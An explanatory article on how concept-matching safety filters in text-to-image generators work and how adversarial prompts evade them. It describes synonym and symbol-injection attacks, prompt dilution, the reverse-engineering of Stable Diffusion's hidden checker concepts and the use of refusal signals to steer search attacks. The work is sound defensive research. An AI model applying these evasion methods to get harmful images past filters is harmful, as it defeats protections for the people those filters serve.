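# Detecting adversarial prompts that evade concept-based safety filters in generative models

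## What are concept-based filters and adversarial prompts?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. Companies that offer one to the public usually run safety filters alongside it to block sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited images. A concept-based filter measures how close a request, or the finished image, is to each subject on a list of forbidden subjects, and blocks anything that is too close to any of them. Adversarial prompts get past such a filter and still produce a prohibited image. Some are written by people who use euphemisms, and others are generated by search programs. Both the filters and the attacks act on the numbers that a model computes while turning a prompt into an image.

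### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion, an open model used in many studies of filters, first uses a tokenizer to split a prompt such as "a red kite over a beach" into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). The tokenizer adds a start token before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, then fills the remaining places with padding. In version 1.4, which *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines in some detail, the sequence always has 77 places. The text encoder, a neural network, then turns each place into a list of 768 numbers, so even this short prompt becomes a 77 by 768 table.

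That encoder is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it jointly with an image encoder on 400 million pictures and the texts that went with them. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of text and picture. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. For two lists of numbers a and b, cosine similarity is

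$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, with similar meanings close together. Training places a caption about a kite near photographs of kites and other captions about kites. The cosine similarity of two embeddings depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. Because texts and images share one space, a filter can use this measure to compare a forbidden word with either a prompt or a picture.

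Such a comparison needs one embedding for the whole prompt, and CLIP takes it from the end-of-sequence token. The encoder computes each token's representation only from that token and the ones before it, so only the end-of-sequence token carries the meaning of the complete prompt, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *AEIOU*. Qi and colleagues measured how strongly each token draws on the others, and the end-of-sequence token ranked first in every prompt of two test sets, one benign and one adversarial. This is expected given the architecture, but it supports treating that token as the encoder's summary of the prompt.

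*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion takes the full sequence of token embeddings, while CLIP's summary embedding of the text is a projection of the end-of-sequence embedding alone. A filter that compares these summaries therefore uses less information than the generator does.

The picture itself begins as random noise. To save computation, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process from pixels into a compressed version of the image, the latent, whose height and width are typically an eighth of the original according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). A second network predicts the noise in the current latent, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, often fifty times. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which mix information from the token embeddings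 into each region of the emerging picture. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\bigr)$$

Here z_t is the latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt, and η, usually about 7.5, sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. This method is called classifier-free guidance. The difference in brackets steers the noise towards a kite and a beach. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

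Other generators do not rely on CLIP alone. Flux.1 combines it with a second text encoder, T5, and Sana replaces it with a language model, Gemma 2. In T5, every position carries information about the whole sentence, so the last token has no special role. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes a broader shift from diffusion models to multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. Findings about the end-of-sequence token apply most directly to generators built on CLIP.

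### Where a filter can sit

A filter can check the prompt, the partly generated latent, or the final image. Checking the prompt takes little compute because it happens before image generation, but the filter has to predict the image from the text. Checking the final image, as the Stable Diffusion safety checker does, gives direct evidence but requires generating the whole image first. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) observes that most safeguards check either the prompt or the final image. Checks during generation are newer. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that decides after 15 of 50 steps, which cut generation time by more than 60% for the requests it stopped.

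Another option is to change the picture instead of refusing the prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction to the two above, based on a text that lists inappropriate subjects, and steers each step away from that prediction.

Wherever it sits, a filter needs a rule. In concept matching the rule is short. With C as the concept list, f as the encoder and τ as a threshold, the filter blocks prompt p if

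$$\max_{c \in C} \cos\bigl(f(p), f(c)\bigr) \ge \tau$$

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially this as the common design. One score over the threshold is enough to block, regardless of closeness to harmless subjects.

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than from a list of concepts. Its developers collect prompts or images labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and training fits a boundary between the two groups. An operator can extend a concept list by adding a word, whereas extending a classifier requires new examples. But a classifier can combine many weak signals that match no single concept. Both kinds of filter can use embeddings. For example, the prompt check in *InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, is a classifier that takes the generator's own text embeddings as input and grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign.

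Commercial services may use neither design in its pure form. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that runs policy checks before generation, followed by a second model that reasons about the user's intent and monitors both the inputs and the final image. Success against a concept list is weak evidence that an attack would also work on such a system.

### What makes a prompt adversarial

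A prompt is adversarial when it passes the filter and the generator still renders content that the filter should have blocked. Zhang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for a small change to a harmful prompt that gets it past the filter while keeping the result as close as possible to the harmful meaning. But a prompt that stays close in meaning may still not produce the harmful image. *InGuard* reports that when prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack tuned against early versions of Stable Diffusion, were tested on five recent generators, the share that produced pornographic images ranged from 1.2% to 25.5%. The same prompt can work as an attack on one system and fail on another, so "adversarial" always refers to a particular filter and generator.

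A plain harmful prompt asks openly for forbidden content, and any working filter should catch most of these. Hard benign prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones in words or subject. Qi and colleagues give the examples of bridesmaids' dresses in nude tones and a medical exercise on treating gunshot wounds. The benchmark that accompanies *InGuard* includes a round blue robot animal without ears, which looks like the protected cartoon character Doraemon but is allowed under the benchmark's rules. A detector that catches adversarial prompts by flagging everything close to a forbidden subject will also block these harmless prompts.

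Qi and colleagues sort attacks into two families. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit words with indirect ones, so the prompt stays readable but avoids the familiar wording that a filter relies on. Symbol injection inserts strings that mean little to a person but that the text encoder places near forbidden content. Fluent rewording is best seen as an extreme form of vocabulary substitution, in which the whole request becomes natural prose that implies the content without any single word revealing it.

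The boundaries between kinds of adversarial prompts are not sharp. SneakyPrompt, an attack that automatically searches for replacements for sensitive terms, has one version that uses ordinary words and another that uses invented ones. Wang and colleagues warn that robustness against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for "adversarial prompts" that pools different kinds of attack.

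### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector scores each prompt, with higher scores for more suspicious ones, and is tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. If it flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the benign ones at a certain threshold, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. A lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also block more benign ones, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

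AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It compares every harmful prompt with every benign one and is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. If this happens in 9,700 of 10,000 pairs, the AUROC is 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A service still has to pick a threshold, and most of its users presumably want nothing forbidden. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the detector above would stop 90 of them, but also 495 of the 9,900 benign requests. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, commonly 1%. In the small test, that means raising the threshold until only one benign prompt is flagged. If 62 harmful prompts still score above it, the true positive rate is 62%. Because this figure depends on a single benign prompt, such measurements need large benign sets. Li and colleagues fix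 the false positive rate at 5% on 300 benign prompts, so their threshold depends on at most 15 false alarms.

AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate can rank detectors differently. Wang and colleagues compared OpenAI's Moderation service with GuardT2I, a detector that translates a prompt's embedding back into words and examines those words. GuardT2I had the higher AUROC, 0.92 against 0.86, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 35% of harmful prompts, while the Moderation service caught 50%.

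Attack success rate is the share of an attacker's attempts that produce forbidden content. If 10 of the 100 harmful prompts get past the detector and 4 of those produce the forbidden image, the attack success rate is 4%. Not all papers count this way. For filters outside the generator, Qi and colleagues count every prompt that gets through, which would make the rate 10%. For defences inside the generator, they count unsafe images, with three images per prompt.

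The choice of what counts as a successful attack can greatly change the result. OpenAI tested its safeguards with prompts written to produce violations. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. Counting every unblocked prompt as a success would give a success rate of about 78% instead of 1.09%.

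### The recurring test sets

Four collections turn up again and again in this research.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") | 4,703 real user prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity |
| MMA | Machine-optimised symbol-injection prompts for sexual content, from the MMA-Diffusion attack |
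| SneakyPrompt | Sexual prompts in which a search program has replaced the sensitive terms, in a natural-word and an invented-word version |
| COCO captions | People's descriptions of photographs, the usual source of benign prompts |

Prompt sets with the same name can differ between papers. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 successful prompts that the MMA researchers had released, but generated their own SneakyPrompt prompts with the public code, so their SneakyPrompt set may differ from the one in another paper. They also removed every COCO caption that contained a sensitive word, which left 25,008 captions and hardly any hard benign prompts.

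I2P is harder to classify as adversarial. Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching Lexica, a public archive of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for images that matched 26 keywords and phrases, then collecting the prompts that produced them. They did not test whether the prompts could pass a filter. An automated toxicity score rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss nearly all of them. Not every prompt leads to an inappropriate image. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt, two image classifiers labelled 39% of the images inappropriate, and one of those classifiers was prone to false alarms.

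Researchers disagree about how to classify I2P prompts. Qi and colleagues classify them as vocabulary substitution, Zhang and colleagues include them among their adversarial sets, and Wang and colleagues treat them as ordinary harmful prompts. Under the two-part definition, an I2P prompt is adversarial only if it passes the filter being tested and produces the forbidden image, so each prompt has to be checked individually. A high detection rate on I2P shows that a detector can recognise indirect or unintended requests for harmful images, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector can catch prompts an attacker has optimised to get past a filter.

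## How does matching against a list of concepts work, and why can it be circumvented?

The simplest form of concept matching searches the prompt for words on a list. Other versions compare the prompt's embedding with those of the listed concepts, so a prompt can match a concept without naming it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker makes the same kind of comparison with the finished image. All three methods let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, and better lists would only partly fix this.

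### Word lists

A word-list filter blocks a prompt if it contains any listed word or phrase. Substring search finds entries even inside longer words, so an entry for "gun" catches "guns" and "gunfight", but also "begun". Matching only whole words avoids this false alarm but misses "guns" unless that word is also on the list.

The method is fast, and an operator can explain every decision by pointing to the word that triggered it. Commercial services use it. The image generator Midjourney bans certain words in prompts, according to *Midjourney*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Microsoft's content moderation service offers blocklists that match exact text only, as well as an option that uses embeddings to find text with a similar meaning.

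The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that Midjourney's filter rejected many medical terms for the female reproductive system but accepted "liver" and "kidney". Midjourney drew a stethoscope but refused to draw a speculum. A data analyst could not get a picture of a placenta for a friend, a biologist who studies the organ. But when the analyst used the British spelling of a blocked medical phrase, the prompt passed and produced pictures of naked and injured bodies. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that restricting prompts this way produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

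A more carefully compiled list can do much better on plain harmful prompts. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 harmful prompts in 14 categories, from pornography and weapons to company logos and political figures. Existing word lists missed many of these subjects, so they wrote their own. They generated two images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a prompt as successful if at least one image was risky. Without a filter, 79.0% of prompts succeeded. The new list cut this to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% for a trained text classifier and 51.0% and 66.2% for two image classifiers.

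That result somewhat overstates the list's effectiveness, because the researchers wrote the list for the same categories that they tested. The comparison also included only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the list would block. The list reduced the success rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 2.1%, but 22.2% of prompts about weapons and conflict still succeeded, as did 29.4% in a mixed category of disturbing images. Disturbing scenes are harder to catch with a list because prompts can describe them entirely in ordinary words, whereas pornography has a fairly fixed vocabulary.

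### The cosine threshold rule

Comparing embeddings lets the filter match a concept without its exact wording, so a description of a shoot-out can match "gun" even if it never uses the word. The operator runs every listed concept through the text encoder once and stores the resulting embeddings. For each new prompt, the filter encodes only the prompt, computes its cosine similarity to each stored embedding, and compares the highest score with the threshold.

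A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 72.5 degrees, so the filter blocks every embedding within that angle of at least one concept's direction. The blocked region around each concept is a cone. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so even such a wide cone covers a tiny part of the space. But real prompts are not scattered at random, and many harmless ones can lie inside a cone.

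An operator can make the filter stricter by lowering the threshold, which widens every cone, or by adding a concept, which adds a cone. Because the rule keeps the highest similarity, adding concepts can raise a prompt's score but never lower it, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The best-documented example of the rule works on images. It belongs to the software library through which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, distributes Stable Diffusion. After the generator has finished, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding v. The checker compares v with 17 fixed embeddings c₁ to c₁₇, each made from a word or short phrase, and computes a score for each:

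$$s_i = \cos(v, c_i) - \tau_i + a$$

Every concept has its own threshold τᵢ. If any score is above zero, the checker replaces the picture with a black one. Before computing these scores, the checker compares the picture with three additional "special care" concepts, which also have their own thresholds. If the picture matches any of them, the adjustment a changes from zero to 0.01, which effectively lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

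Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19. Its score is −0.005, so the user sees the picture unless another concept matches. If the picture also matches a special care concept, which doesn't block a picture by itself, the score rises to 0.005 and the user gets a black square.

The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale that ends at 1. They can be this low because CLIP was trained only to score true pairs of text and picture above false ones, so even a true pair can have a modest similarity. Suitable thresholds therefore depend on the encoder, and someone has to find them by trial. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation, describes the thresholds as hand-engineered.

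According to the same document, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. They published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words anyway by comparing the embeddings with those of a large vocabulary. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. They later learned of a list in a repository of the dataset organisation LAION that confirmed the result. When they contacted the developers, the developers gave a different reason for hiding the words, which was to spare users from explicit language.

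All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts described children. The list did not cover violence or gore, and in Rando and colleagues' trials the checker let through violent images, including some that showed children. The special care rule could not help with those because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. These findings describe the checker as it stood in the autumn of 2022. The list was hidden, and developers who built applications on Stable Diffusion had no documentation telling them that it left out violence.

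The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blacked out 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when the same scene showed Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), which the filter's designers probably did not intend. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) reports that the checker blocked a picture of dolphins without indicating which concept the picture had matched. Schramowski and colleagues did not use the checker in their own experiments because of its high false positive rate, though they considered it suitable for warning users.

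*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a more recent paper, compared the Stable Diffusion checker's decisions with human labels. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, against 73.5% for a second image classifier and 89.2% for a moderation API. The agreement rate does not separate missed unsafe images from false alarms. If the sample contained violent images, a checker that only looks for sexual content would have missed many of them at any threshold.

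### Three prompts that no threshold can sort

In this example with invented numbers, a filter uses the cosine rule with a threshold of 0.30 and receives three prompts. A harmful prompt that plainly asks for a sexual image has a highest similarity of 0.34. A reworded version of the same request reaches 0.28. A harmless prompt about students sketching a nude model in a figure-drawing class reaches 0.31.

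| Prompt | Highest similarity | Threshold 0.27 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 0.34 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Reworded harmful | 0.28 | blocks | passes (error) | passes (error) |
| Figure drawing | 0.31 | blocks (error) | blocks (error) | passes |

At a threshold of 0.30, the filter misses the reworded prompt and wrongly blocks the figure-drawing prompt. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 catches the reworded prompt but still blocks the figure-drawing one. Raising it to 0.32 allows the figure-drawing prompt but still misses the reworded one. No threshold gets all three prompts right, because it would have to be both below 0.28 and above 0.31.

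No single threshold can separate the harmful prompts from the harmless one, because the harmless prompt's score lies between the two harmful scores. The AUROC is 0.5, since the harmful prompt scores higher in only one of the two harmful-harmless pairs. Separate thresholds for each concept, as in the Stable Diffusion checker, would help only if the reworded prompt and the figure-drawing prompt scored highest on different concepts, but both would probably score highest on something like "nude".

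Four weaknesses can put real prompts in this position or help an attacker put them there: gaps in the list, the reduction of all evidence to one score, the mismatch between the filter and the generator, and the information an attacker can learn from each refusal.

### Gaps in the list

A filter cannot match a prompt to a concept that is not on its list. The Stable Diffusion safety checker's list omits violence, for example, so an attacker who wants a violent image from a system that relies on it does not need to disguise the prompt.

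Operators can add concepts to the list, but new ones keep appearing. Slang changes, and an election can turn a private citizen into a public figure whose likeness needs protection. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that including every possible concept is hard and leave the choice to whoever deploys the filter. That choice can greatly affect accuracy. When they removed half of the concepts from their trained detector's list, its accuracy on a public set of unsafe prompts fell from 0.794 to 0.600.

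Some categories are also hard to list. "Illegal activity" has no typical look, and a theft may be recognisable only from how two people stand in relation to a handbag. Cartoon characters can be listed by name, but a prompt can describe a character without naming it. Howe compared Midjourney's additions to its list to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new target appears for every one the player hits. Each addition also brings more false alarms, because a longer list can raise scores but never lower them.

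### One score for the whole prompt

The next two weaknesses are easier to state with sets. Let P be the set of prompts that the filter passes, and let H be the set of prompts that the generator turns into a harmful image:

$$P = \{\,p : \max_{c \in C} \cos(f(p), f(c)) < \tau\,\}$$

$$H = \{\,p : \text{the generator renders } p \text{ as a harmful image}\,\}$$

The overlap P ∩ H contains the prompts that pass the filter and still produce what it should have stopped. In the invented example, the reworded prompt is in this overlap. The plain harmful prompt is in H but not in P, so the filter correctly blocks it. The figure-drawing prompt is in neither set, so blocking it is a false alarm. An ordinary prompt about a kite is in P but not in H. A perfect filter would leave the overlap empty and put every harmless prompt in P.

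Whether a prompt belongs to P depends only on its highest similarity to any listed concept. A harmful and a harmless prompt with the same highest similarity are therefore always classified the same way, whatever the threshold and however much the other evidence differs. Suppose the figure-drawing prompt has a similarity of 0.31 to "nude" and less than 0.15 to every other listed concept, whereas the reworded prompt has similarities between 0.25 and 0.28 to eight of them. Eight near misses are suspicious in a way that one isolated match is not, but using only the maximum discards this pattern. The figure-drawing prompt's similarity to "art class" and "charcoal sketch" doesn't count in its favor either, because the list contains only forbidden concepts. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues aim to address these problems by comparing a prompt with whole groups of harmful and benign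 examples.

Information is lost even earlier, when the encoder compresses an entire prompt or picture into one embedding. If only a few of a picture's many details are sexual, its embedding lies further from a sexual concept than the embedding of a picture with only sexual content. Rando and colleagues call this effect prompt dilution, and in their trials one diluted prompt escaped the checker about half the time. A person would still consider a street scene explicit if it contained an explicit figure, however many harmless buildings surrounded it.

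Liu and colleagues see a similar problem in text, where the other words in a prompt weaken its match with the concept it contains. This dilution can be unintentional, since people who use image generators often write long, detailed prompts. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing a picture into parts and checking each one, or retraining the encoder to give explicit content more weight. Both keep the threshold but stop harmless surroundings from lowering the score.

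### Filter and generator process prompts differently

P depends only on the filter's encoder and concept list, while H depends on the generator, so the boundaries of the two sets need not coincide. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute the weakness of prompt filters to this mismatch between the filter and the generator, which process the same text for different purposes and represent it differently.

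A word-list filter checks the letters in a prompt, while the generator works with embeddings, so a prompt that contains no listed word may still have an embedding near a forbidden subject. Replacing the word list with CLIP similarity reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it. The filter compares only CLIP's summary embeddings, and two prompts can have similar summary embeddings but produce different images. If the generator uses another text encoder, such as T5, alongside or instead of CLIP, then CLIP only partly influences the image or does not influence it at all.

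The experiments in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* show that different attacks exploit different gaps. MMA, which uses symbol injection, had high success rates against the researchers' word list in several categories. It did worst against a text classifier that works on the meaning of the prompt, because the inserted strings still carried the forbidden meaning in the classifier's representation. Prompts that a language model had reworded, however, often got past this classifier, especially when they relied on metaphor.

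Running several filters together helps because a prompt then has to lie in the passing set of every filter, which shrinks the overlap with H. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, combining the word list, the text classifier and the two image classifiers reduced the success rate of undisguised prompts to 8.9%, from 11.9% for the word list alone. Attacks still succeeded to some extent. However, a harmless prompt also has to pass every filter, so false alarms add up.

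The set H is not fixed either. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt may give a harmful picture on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Researchers therefore need a convention, such as counting a prompt as harmful if one image out of two is risky. H also changes with the generator, as the large differences in MMA's success across recent models show. Replacing the generator therefore changes the overlap even when the filter and its list stay the same, which is a reason to test the filter again after every model update.

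### What each refusal reveals

Each time a filter blocks a prompt or lets an image through, it reveals whether the prompt scored above or below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that search-based attacks depend on this clear allow-or-block signal, since a search program can use it to steer towards prompts that pass and keep the harmful meaning. The attacker can do this without access to the concept list, the threshold or the encoder.

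A filter's refusal message can help people evade it. In 2023, according to The Intercept, Midjourney's refusals named the banned word, as in "The word 'abortion' is banned", while OpenAI's DALL-E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy. Naming the word helps honest users rephrase or complain, but it also shows people trying to get around the list which word to avoid. Hugging Face's code for the Stable Diffusion checker does not tell the user which concept matched, but it suggests trying again with a different prompt or seed, the number that determines the starting noise. This left Boykis guessing why dolphins had caused a problem, and it encourages people with bad intentions to try again.

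A service can make probing harder. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* warn that an input may break the rules even if the automatic filter lets it through, and that violations can lead to a ban. A long series of refusals from one account is itself suspicious. *Disciplined Diffusion* instead returns a picture with the harmful regions altered, so the user never sees a refusal. This gives an attacker a weaker signal, though they can still check the picture for the forbidden content.

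None of this protects an open model, because anyone can download the Stable Diffusion checker and compute its scores directly, or remove it. Hiding the filter's answers matters for hosted services, where the provider controls the filter and sees every attempt. Attackers who know the complete detector are harder to stop, and any replacement for concept matching must also deal with them.

### How untrained matchers score on CoPro

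If the arguments so far are right, concept matching should work for openly harmful requests and work less well when the wording changes. Liu and colleagues built a dataset, CoPro (short for "Concepts and Prompts"), that allows a fairly direct test of this. It contains 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts, some safe and some unsafe.

Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, wrote short image captions that had to include the exact name of a concept. These captions form the explicit version. For the synonym version, a language model replaced the concept with an expression of similar meaning. For the adversarial version, a search program replaced it with a string of tokens chosen to keep CLIP's embedding of the prompt close to that of the original. To make the safe prompts, a language model rewrote the same captions to remove the harmful content. In the researchers' example, a man who gets murdered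 gets kissed instead.

The researchers trained their own detector, described in the next section, on 578 of the concepts and held out 145. This split does not affect a matcher that requires no training. For both sets, the filter's list contained exactly the concepts being tested, so missing concepts cannot explain the failures.

They tested three such matchers. The word list used substring search. CLIPScore applied the cosine rule to CLIP embeddings, and BERTScore applied the same rule with a similarity measure that compares texts token by token using BERT, an older language model. These are the results for the 578 concepts:

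| Matcher | Measure | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| CLIPScore | AUROC | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| BERTScore | AUROC | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 |

A word list has no adjustable threshold, so it has no AUROC, but Liu and colleagues measured accuracy for all three methods. Accuracy is the share of prompts, safe and unsafe together, that the filter classifies correctly. Plain string search works well when a prompt names its subject. On explicit prompts, the word list's accuracy was 0.805, against 0.628 for CLIPScore and 0.632 for BERTScore. For the 145 other concepts, it reached 0.895, higher than every other method in that test, including a language model and the researchers' own detector.

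The list's errors on explicit prompts were probably almost all false alarms, because every unsafe prompt in that version of the test was supposed to contain a listed word. If all of them were false alarms, the list blocked 39% of the safe prompts, since its accuracy was 0.805 and the test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The shorter list of 145 concepts would have blocked 21%. Liu and colleagues do not report this breakdown, but it would be consistent with substring search, which finds more accidental matches as the list grows.

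Once the listed word is removed from a prompt, a word list does about as well as a filter that passes everything. It catches a few prompts only because they contain another listed word. Embedding methods compare meanings, so they should handle synonyms better, but their AUROC of about 0.59 is only slightly better than chance. On adversarial prompts, CLIPScore (0.504) and BERTScore (0.481) did no better than chance.

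The search program was meant to keep each altered prompt at the same point in CLIP's space as the original, but it can't have fully succeeded, because CLIPScore did worse on the adversarial prompts than on the explicit ones. Even so, Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned the altered prompts into unsafe images almost as often, in 22.1% of cases against 23.2% for the explicit versions, according to two automatic image classifiers. This seems to result from the mismatch between filter and generator, although the unaltered part of each caption may account for some of the unsafe images.

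More than three quarters of CoPro's unsafe prompts did not lead to an image that the classifiers labelled unsafe. The classifiers make mistakes on generated images, but many of the prompts probably still fail the second half of the definition of an adversarial prompt, which requires the forbidden content to appear. The dataset therefore mainly tests whether a filter recognises a harmful subject in altered wording. It is also a weak test of how filters handle hard benign prompts, because the rewriting instructions called for very positive sentences, and a kiss is easier to tell from a murder than a figure-drawing class is from pornography.

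In a further test, Liu and colleagues replaced the adversarial strings with those of three other attacks. CLIPScore's AUROC dropped to 0.361 for SneakyPrompt, 0.266 for Ring-A-Bell and 0.145 for P4D, where the harmful prompt scored higher than the harmless one in only about one pair out of seven. The altered prompts were usually further from every listed concept than harmless captions were, and the rule treats greater distance as a sign of safety. Reversing the rule would catch more of these prompts but let through plain harmful ones, for which high similarity is still the better warning.

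## Can a trained comparison make concept matching reliable?

CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, not to recognise whether a sentence contains a particular concept. Liu and colleagues built the CoPro dataset to train a detector, Latent Guard (2024), to do this directly. Latent Guard keeps the editable concept list and threshold of ordinary concept matching, but learns how to compare a prompt with a concept. On CoPro, it does far better than the untrained matchers, even when the wording is disguised. In other teams' tests, however, it missed more than half of the plainly worded harmful prompts in some sets.

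### Learning from matched pairs

Latent Guard trains on 32,528 pairs of captions from CoPro, covering 578 concepts. Each pair contains an unsafe caption and a safe version that a language model made from it. If a man gets murdered in one caption and kissed in the other, the words "a man gets" don't distinguish the unsafe caption from the safe one, so the detector has to learn from the words that changed.

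Training leaves the text encoder alone and adjusts only a small add-on. The add-on receives the token embeddings of the concept, z_c, and of the prompt, z_p. Linear layers turn z_c into queries Q, and z_p into keys K and values V. Cross-attention then weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_{p,c} = W(AV)$$

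A contains the weights, d is the length of each query and key, and W is one more linear layer. The final version uses d = 128 and runs 16 of these calculations in parallel, then joins their results and applies W.

Suppose, for illustration, that the concept is "murder" and the words of "a man gets murdered" have relevance scores of 0, 0, 1 and 4. Softmax would turn these scores into weights of about 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.92, so "murdered" would almost entirely determine the prompt's embedding. The weights change with the concept, so a prompt has a separate embedding h_{p,c} for each concept on the list. Plain CLIP similarity uses the same prompt embedding for every concept, so harmless details can dilute a match.

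Another linear layer turns z_c into the concept's embedding, h_c. A contrastive loss then pulls h_c towards the unsafe prompt that contains the concept and pushes it away from other prompts. A batch of 64 pairs provides 127 of these other prompts: the unsafe prompt's safe twin, the 63 other unsafe prompts and the 63 other safe ones. Training used only explicit captions, so synonyms and adversarial strings first appeared in the tests.

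Once trained, Latent Guard blocks prompt p if

$$\min_{c \in C}\,\bigl[1-\cos(h_c, h_{p,c})\bigr] < \gamma$$

The expression in brackets is the cosine distance, and γ is the threshold. As in the untrained rule, a single close concept is enough. An operator can add a newly elected president's name by computing one more h_c, without retraining.

### Results on CoPro

The table gives AUROC for the full detector and for two versions that each lack one component. "New" concepts did not appear in training, but the researchers put them on the list for the test.

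| Version | Known, explicit | Known, synonym | Known, adversarial | New, explicit | New, synonym | New, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| No cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| No safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

CLIPScore had an AUROC of 0.504 on adversarial prompts about known concepts, so training made a large difference. The add-on did about as well on adversarial prompts about new concepts as on those about known ones, which suggests that it learned a fairly general way of finding a concept in a sentence.

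Most of the gain comes from including safe prompts in training, as the bottom row shows. Without them, AUROC on adversarial prompts about known concepts falls from 0.908 to 0.587, while on explicit prompts it falls only to 0.922. A detector trained only to tell unsafe captions about different concepts apart can rely on the concept word, so training does little to teach it features that still work when the wording changes. Adding safe captions about similar subjects removes some of these shortcuts.

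But this ablation removed every safe prompt, including the twins of other concepts in the batch. So it shows that safe examples are essential, but not how much the matching contributes. Training with unrelated safe captions would have tested that.

Replacing cross-attention lowered AUROC on adversarial strings by 0.09 for the known concepts and 0.05 for the new ones, but had little effect on explicit prompts.

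Liu and colleagues also had a language model with 7 billion parameters classify each prompt without a concept list. It was more accurate than Latent Guard on adversarial prompts about known concepts (0.867 against 0.829) but less accurate on explicit prompts (0.747 against 0.868). Both tests used the same safe prompts, so the language model must have flagged a larger share of the adversarial prompts than of the explicit ones. The garbled strings in the adversarial prompts may have triggered it. If so, its advantage might disappear against an attack written in fluent language.

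The language model took 383 milliseconds per prompt. Latent Guard added about 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory with 578 concepts. In trials with up to 3,000 concepts, it added at most about 35 milliseconds. These figures leave out the text encoding, which the generator has to do anyway. Wang and colleagues measured 168 milliseconds per query in their own setup, so the speed advantage may depend heavily on the implementation.

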